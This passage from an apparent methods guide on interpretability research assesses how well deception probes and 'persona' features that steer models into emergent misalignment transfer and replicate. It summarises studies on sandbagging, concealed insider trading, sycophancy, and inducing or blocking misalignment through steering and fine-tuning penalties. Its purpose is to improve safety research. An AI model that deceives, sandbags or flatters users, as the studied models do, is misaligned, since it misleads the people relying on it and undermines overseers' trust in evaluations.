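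They also found that some variation between prompts comes from the scoring. The usual score divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect and measures how far the ratio is from 1. If the full model's effect is 0.50 and the circuit's is 0.45, the score is 0.1. If the full model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.06, the gap is still 0.05 but the score is 5. Per-prompt results should include the raw effects, because ratios can make harmless differences look like complete failures.

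### Reading a failed transfer

If a feature has no effect on the behaviour on new prompts, it may have been the wrong feature. The model may also produce what looks like one behaviour in several ways, or the new prompts may not elicit the behaviour.

If the car-dealer feature isn't active on deceptive emails, the researcher can test it on chats with honest dealers. If it is active there too, it was tracking the dealer role or the chat format. Otherwise, it may track deception, but only in car-dealer chats.

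Training a new probe on the new prompts also helps. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends scoring one frozen direction across all conditions and reporting its scores beside those of the refitted probes. Yoo and Skapars (2026) made this comparison in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. Their deception probe, trained on Roleplaying, had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Probes trained on the new sets scored at least 0.93 and 0.869, so the activations contained information that separated the labels.

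A better probe was possible with the original training data. Yoo and Skapars broke the activations down into 100 components, had a language model describe each one, and kept the 19 it rated most likely to generalise. A probe trained on the same Roleplaying answers but limited to these components reached 0.881 on insider trading, though only 0.662 on sandbagging. The first probe had apparently relied on surface details of the role-play.

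However, a refitted probe can succeed for the wrong reason. In one control from *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes could still distinguish the instructions even though the responses stated nothing that could be true or false. The new prompts need the same checks for confounds as the old ones.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that one label can cover several things. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophancy, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. In Llama 70B, transfer to sycophancy was better before the model was trained as an assistant (0.74) than after (0.62), so this training seems to have made the model represent sycophancy less like other kinds of falsehood.

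A single probe trained on all the kinds did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that poor transfer between two kinds does not disprove it. But a probe that added up a separate direction for each kind could also do well on all of them, so a stricter test would leave one kind out of the training. The general direction also looks less useful for causal claims, because steering along it slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind increased it.

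The last possibility is that the new prompts contain no deception. Researchers often test lie detectors on models that they have trained to lie, but *Did you lie?* (2026) cites a concern that such models may not hold the beliefs that their lies are supposed to contradict. Whether a prompt contains deception can also depend on how lying is defined. Von Klinski's group counts it as a lie when a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, because the ordinary assistant believes otherwise and users see the same falsehood either way. A probe that follows the character's beliefs fails their test, but someone who defines lying by those beliefs might call its answer correct.

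For steering, the prompts must also leave room for the behaviour to change. On Bajwa and Poesio's Roleplaying prompts, the unsteered model already scored 6.7 out of 10 for deception, so steering could have added at most 3.3 points.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) sets a good standard for new prompts, which should give the behaviour a chance to appear without naming it. The study then kept only sets of prompts on which steering towards a behaviour changed the judged level of that behaviour. This makes sense for studying side effects, but it would make a test of transfer circular, because it would exclude the prompts on which steering fails.

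A better check, which doesn't involve the feature, is to ask the model outright to deceive on the new prompts and see whether blind raters notice a difference. If they do, the prompts allow for deception and the raters can recognise it. To test whether the feature detects deception, the researcher should also have the raters confirm that some answers are deceptive even when the model wasn't told to deceive. She should do this before looking at the feature, because once a test has failed, it is easy to blame the prompts for not eliciting deception.

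## Replicating the claim independently

A researcher who tests her feature on new kinds of prompts usually still relies on the same model, SAE and grader. Another team can change these too. But "replication" can mean anything from rerunning a script to finding the same direction by other means, and some kinds expose much more circularity than others.

### Four ways to repeat a result

| What the second team does | What it can expose | What it leaves in place |
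|---|---|---|
| Reruns the code on the same prompts | Coding errors, luck in the sampled answers | Every effect of reusing the prompts |
| Tests the same feature on new prompts | Luck with the old prompts, confounds absent from the new ones | Quirks of the model and the grader |
| Repeats the procedure on a new model | Effects peculiar to one model or SAE | Confounds in the prompts, the boost from picking a winner |
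| Finds or tests the direction by a new method | Effects peculiar to one technique | Confounds in any prompts or grader that both methods use |

Rerunning the code is worthwhile because a bug could produce the whole effect. But the same prompts will select much the same features, so matching the published figures doesn't show whether the selection inflated those figures.

A success on a new model is easy to overinterpret. No feature in Llama corresponds by number to a feature in GPT-4o, so the second team has to search again, and it will again report the best of many candidates. Even if no feature affects deception in either model, each search can produce an impressive result by chance, and both teams will think they have found a deception feature. Comparing the number of features that work with the number that work in a control group of similar size gives better evidence.

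### Persona features in four open models

Vetter and colleagues repeated OpenAI's search for persona features on four openly available models. They ranked each model's features on the same 44 prompts that Wang and colleagues used, separately for models fine-tuned on harmful medical, legal and security answers. From the 200 features that had risen most in each subject, they picked about 30 per model, mainly because their descriptions mentioned topics such as jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. They steered well-behaved models with these features, sampled 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions, and had GPT-4o-mini grade them.

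| Model | Features tried | Induced misalignment | Best feature | Highest rate after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The last column gives the highest rate across the three subjects. The paper's summary lists only 22.9% for Llama, which makes its best feature look stronger than fine-tuning.

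Twenty-five of the 126 features induced misalignment. The weakest produced it in 4.4% of answers, and 17 produced it in at least 10%. Because the paper reports how many features failed, readers can tell that the successes were not picked from a much larger, unreported search.

The cartoonish style of OpenAI's training data, suggested earlier as the explanation for the many sarcasm features OpenAI found, cannot be the only reason such features appear. Vetter and colleagues used subtly harmful answers written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after the dataset's makers had removed the overtly harmful ones, and sarcasm features still rose. One in Gemma 2 ranked fourth or fifth in all three subjects, and steering with it made 10.4% of answers misaligned.

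### Selected features against random ones

For three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features from the same pool of 200. They took each feature's highest misalignment rate at a strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less, then averaged these rates:

| Model | Average, selected | Average, random | Best selected feature | Upper limit for best random feature |
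|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% | 35.0% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% | 24.6% | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% | 16.3% | 10% |

The last column follows from the averages. If 50 features average 0.06%, their rates add up to 3%, so no single feature can exceed 3%. The best selected feature therefore beats the best random one in all three models, even though there were more random features to choose from, so luck in picking the best feature cannot explain the result.

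The comparison also supports the descriptions. Both groups came from the same pool, so the selected features did better because of what their descriptions said. The descriptions were based on other texts, so they could easily have failed to predict what steering would do. But they were far from reliable, since the four to seven successful features in each model account for about four fifths of the selected group's total and most of the rest did very little.

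Vetter and colleagues tried only features from this pool, so their finding that a feature's rise did not predict how well it steered applies only within it. Features in the top 200 may still be far more likely to work than the other 130,000 or more. Testing this would require steering with random features from the whole dictionary.

Subtracting features from misaligned models gave mixed results. In Gemma 3, a feature described as "AI Colonization Briefing" caused the least misalignment of the nine, at 4.4%. Yet subtracting it from the medical model reduced misalignment from 35.0% to 4.2%, the largest reduction of the nine. In Gemma 2, a feature about gender roles caused misalignment in 35% of answers, but subtracting it from the legal model lowered the rate only from 16.7% to 14.6%. So the claim that one feature controls misalignment in both directions holds much better for some features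 than for others.

### What was not independent

The replication kept OpenAI's 44 prompts for ranking the features. At least two of the eight test questions, "hey I feel bored" and the one about being ruler of the world, are also among the 44. This overlap probably inflated the steering rates only a little, because a feature's rank within the pool did not predict its effect. However, both sets of prompts come from Betley and colleagues, so the replication tests the result on new models but on hardly any new kinds of prompts.

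Vetter and colleagues' choice of steering strength was more circular than the original study's, which did not depend on how much misalignment each strength produced. They used the strength that produced the most misalignment with at most 10% of answers incoherent, and they measured this on the same eight questions that supplied the reported rates. They also tried extra strengths for promising features.

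With 240 answers per strength, sampling luck would add only a few points to the result for the best of several strengths. Luck may also have helped some features stay within the limit of 24 incoherent answers out of 240. Eight of the 25 successful features had 23 or 24, and a strength with a true incoherence rate of 12% would pass about a fifth of the time.

The small number of questions is a bigger problem for estimating the size of the effect. If the rate for the 62% feature varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over eight questions has a standard error of about 11 points. The feature clearly has a large effect on questions like these, but the rate on the next eight may well differ from 62%.

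Gemma 3 27B, the model with the strongest result, has no random baseline, possibly because testing one feature at one strength took three to five hours on this model. The missing baseline hardly matters for the 62% feature, because random features would need a far larger effect in Gemma 3 than in the other models to come close to that figure. It matters more for the other eight features, which reached between 4% and 13%.

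### The earlier search by Arditi and Chen

In 2025, Arditi and Chen had already found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They ranked features using the medical questions from fine-tuning rather than the 44 prompts, and highlighted ten features per model. According to Vetter and colleagues, three of their four successful Llama features and one of their five successful Qwen features had also appeared in that earlier work.

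If both teams had drawn at random from the same 200 features, they would have had about 0.2 matches on average in Llama and 0.25 in Qwen. The three matches in Llama are far more than chance would produce, but the one in Qwen is not. Both teams also favoured features with sinister descriptions, which makes matches more likely.

The agreement in Llama is evidence that these features can be found without the 44 prompts. But Vetter and colleagues used Arditi and Chen's SAEs for Llama and Qwen, so both teams searched the same two sets of features. About 0.5% of the text used to train those SAEs was harmful fine-tuning data, which could have made features for such text easier to find. The Gemma results are more independent because they came from general-purpose SAEs made by other developers.

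### Training on text that activates the features

Vetter and colleagues also tested the persona account without steering. If a feature causes misalignment, fine-tuning a model on text that strongly activates that feature might make the model misaligned. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated each of 23 features, then fine-tuned on the top 1,000 for each. The targeted feature's activation rose in 21 of 23 cases.

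Training on cleaned-up documents for three of the features produced little misalignment. At most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent. This is only weak evidence against the claim that the features cause misalignment, because a model trained on web pages may stop answering like an assistant. Models trained on the raw documents often replied with text resembling a web page.

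Question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the documents worked better. They led to 10.4% misaligned answers in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents. But the researchers had scored the first group of documents for misaligned content and kept high-scoring pairs, and they describe no such filtering for the random documents. The filter could explain much of the difference, whether or not the features matter.

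### Blocking the features on separate test prompts

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, kept selection and testing further apart. They used the 44 prompts to choose 20 features in Llama 3.1 8B, with an SAE from another developer, and tested them on a set of prompts with no overlap. Their intervention was new too. They fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice while penalising any rise in the chosen features:

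total loss = fine-tuning loss + λ · Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is a feature's activation in the model being trained, z₀ is its activation in the original model on the same text, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The sum runs over the chosen features and is averaged over the tokens of the answer. For features whose activation normally falls during harmful fine-tuning, the penalty applies to decreases instead of increases. If misalignment depends on these changes, preventing them should keep the model well behaved.

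The penalty largely prevented misalignment. Without it, 40% of answers to the test prompts were misaligned. This fell to 21% at a λ of 1,000 and to 2.8% at 100,000, although 12% of answers were then incoherent. When the researchers also froze the layers after the one they were penalising, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with almost no extra incoherence. The model still learned to give bad financial advice, so the penalty had not simply stopped it from learning. Penalising random features, or just those that had risen most, worked less well or not at all.

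The penalty reduced misalignment more on the 44 prompts than on the test prompts, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu had expected. This difference is consistent with a real effect that looks larger when the selection prompts are reused to measure it.

The features chosen with financial advice also worked on other training subjects, reducing misalignment by an average of 93% across six subjects at a λ of 13,000. The researchers repeated the whole procedure on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B and again found large reductions. However, the test prompts were still general questions meant to bring out misbehaviour, much like the 44 prompts, and the language model that graded answers during selection also supplied half of the final score.

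With longer training, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. It disappeared when the researchers replaced the trained model's activations at the penalised layer with the original model's during each answer, so it must still have depended on that layer. They searched the layer again and found other features that could steer the model, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower. The original 20 features are therefore an easy way for misalignment to arise, but not the only one.

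### Finding the direction without an SAE

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a single misalignment direction in fine-tuned models instead of searching an SAE's dictionary. Adding this direction to the ordinary chat model made it misaligned. Ablating a direction taken from one fine-tuned model also removed misalignment from others, including models trained on different data. The second result is the better test because those other models were not used to choose the direction.

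Releasing code does not always make such work easy to repeat. Someone who wanted to replicate the study commented on the researchers' LessWrong post that the code had many tools but no notebook to run from start to finish, and that they had to guess the format of an input file. Some guesses like this may affect the result.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists other work that points the same way, including a finding by Arturi and colleagues that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changes overlapping parts of a model's weights. Agreement between such different methods makes it unlikely that the SAEs created the effect. It is weaker evidence that misalignment was measured well, because much of this research uses Betley's questions and a language model as the grader. If one study counts theatrical villainy as misalignment, the others may well do the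 same. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge criticism that this evaluation is unrealistic and sensitive to details such as the numerical thresholds.

### The coffee feature and the coffin

The persona studies mostly tested whether features have an effect. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) looked more closely at the features' labels. They used Llama 3.1 8B, with a ready-made SAE for each of its 32 layers, to try to reproduce Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which included the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

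The replication reproduced the basic results. It used a feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". The feature was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and was more active the more closely a sentence related to coffee. Steering with it changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Features for sadness, lists and hypothetical statements also behaved as their labels suggested.

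The coffin in the title refers to a different feature, in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee". The feature was active on the letters "coff", whether in "coffee" or "coffin". When the researchers subtracted it while the model completed a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The steering result matched the activations, and neither fit the label. Tests that used only prompts about coffee would have confirmed the label.

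The labels also did not reliably distinguish similar features. Layer 18 had five features with coffee in their labels, and the researchers wrote a list of ten terms to suit each one. The matching feature was the most active of the five for only two of the lists. Across the model, three features had the same label, "references to coffee", but were active on different words and had different effects when steered.

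Ronge and colleagues also describe steering as fragile, but their evidence for this is weaker. In one example, they steered with a tennis feature while the model completed "My favorite sport is". The model answered baseball without steering, soccer at a strength of 1 and tennis at 2. They used a fixed random seed and show one short answer per setting, so the switch to soccer may be weak evidence about the feature. A model that sometimes answers "soccer" without steering could switch to it after any small change. Sampling 100 answers at each strength would show whether tennis becomes steadily more common as the strength increases.

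A few examples cannot show how often labels fail either. The researchers picked both the successes and the failures by hand, and their SAEs had about 33,000 features each, compared with up to 34 million in Anthropic's study. Some failures may be due to the smaller dictionaries or the automatic labelling. Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people rely on features for safety. That is a fair concern for someone who plans to use a particular feature, since its label alone doesn't show whether the feature behaves as described.

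They conclude that researchers should focus on the effects of manipulating a feature and how reliably researchers can predict those effects. Anthropic's own study supports this, since attribution predicted a feature's effect on the output much better than the feature's activation did.

### Repeating the training with another seed

Training uses random numbers set by a seed, so running the same code with another seed can produce a somewhat different fine-tuned model or SAE.

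The evidence on fine-tuning seeds is fairly reassuring. Arditi and Chen fine-tuned Llama and Qwen with three seeds each, and their feature sets looked stable across seeds. Ustaomeroglu and Qu averaged their main results over three seeds. Vetter and colleagues used a single seed throughout, so some of the differences between their four models could be due to the particular training run.

Training an SAE with a new random seed can change which features it learns. To check whether a feature recurs, a researcher can train a second SAE on the same activations and find the feature whose direction is closest to the original's. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the closest of 131,072 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.07, so a match of 0.9 would not be due to chance. She should then steer the model with the matching feature on held-out prompts and compare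 its effect with the original's.

If the second SAE has no close match, the steering result still stands, because she can add the original direction to the model whether or not the second SAE contains it. But the claim that the feature is a natural unit of the model's computation is weaker. The second SAE might divide "deception" into one feature for false statements and another for withholding facts. She could then still report that the first direction makes the model deceive, but she would have less reason to call it *the* deception feature.

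None of the persona replications provides this test. Both Vetter's group and Ustaomeroglu and Qu studied the same Llama model with different SAEs, but at different layers (11 and 20), so their features cannot be matched directly.

### What survived

The table includes the reasoning features and the evaluation-awareness probe from earlier sections because they show what can happen to a label when someone tests it on its own.

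| Claim and test | Effect | Size | Label | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona features, four open models (Vetter and colleagues) | Found in all four | Best feature ranged from 16% to 62% | Better than chance at predicting which features steer, but most failed | Tested on eight questions |
| Persona features, blocked in training (Ustaomeroglu and Qu) | Held on separate prompts | Smaller than on the selection prompts | Not tested | Held across subjects, faded with longer training |
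| Anthropic's kind of feature, in Llama (Ronge and colleagues) | Held in chosen examples | Not measured over repeated answers | Right for some features, wrong for others | Varied with layer, strength and context |
| Reasoning features (Ma and colleagues) | Small steering test, no gain in accuracy | Separation from ordinary text was modest | None of 248 passed a strict search | Depended on the texts used for selection |
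| Evaluation-awareness probe (Devbunova) | Separated the original two sets of prompts | Almost perfect on those sets | "Format" fitted better | Failed when format and context were crossed |

Effects replicated better than labels in these cases, but we can't use the table to estimate how often published claims replicate. People tend to replicate famous results or ones they doubt, and Ronge and colleagues looked for failures. The estimate would also depend on which column we counted. For example, the persona claim holds up if the standard is that some feature affects misalignment, but not if the standard is that misalignment requires those particular features.

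Vetter and colleagues found that 25 of 126 features with promising descriptions could steer a model, but that proportion does not measure how often published claims survive replication. To estimate that, someone would have to list all the claims of this kind from, say, one year of a conference and draw a random sample. They would also have to set a pass mark for each column in advance and report every result, including claims whose experiments they could not get to run.
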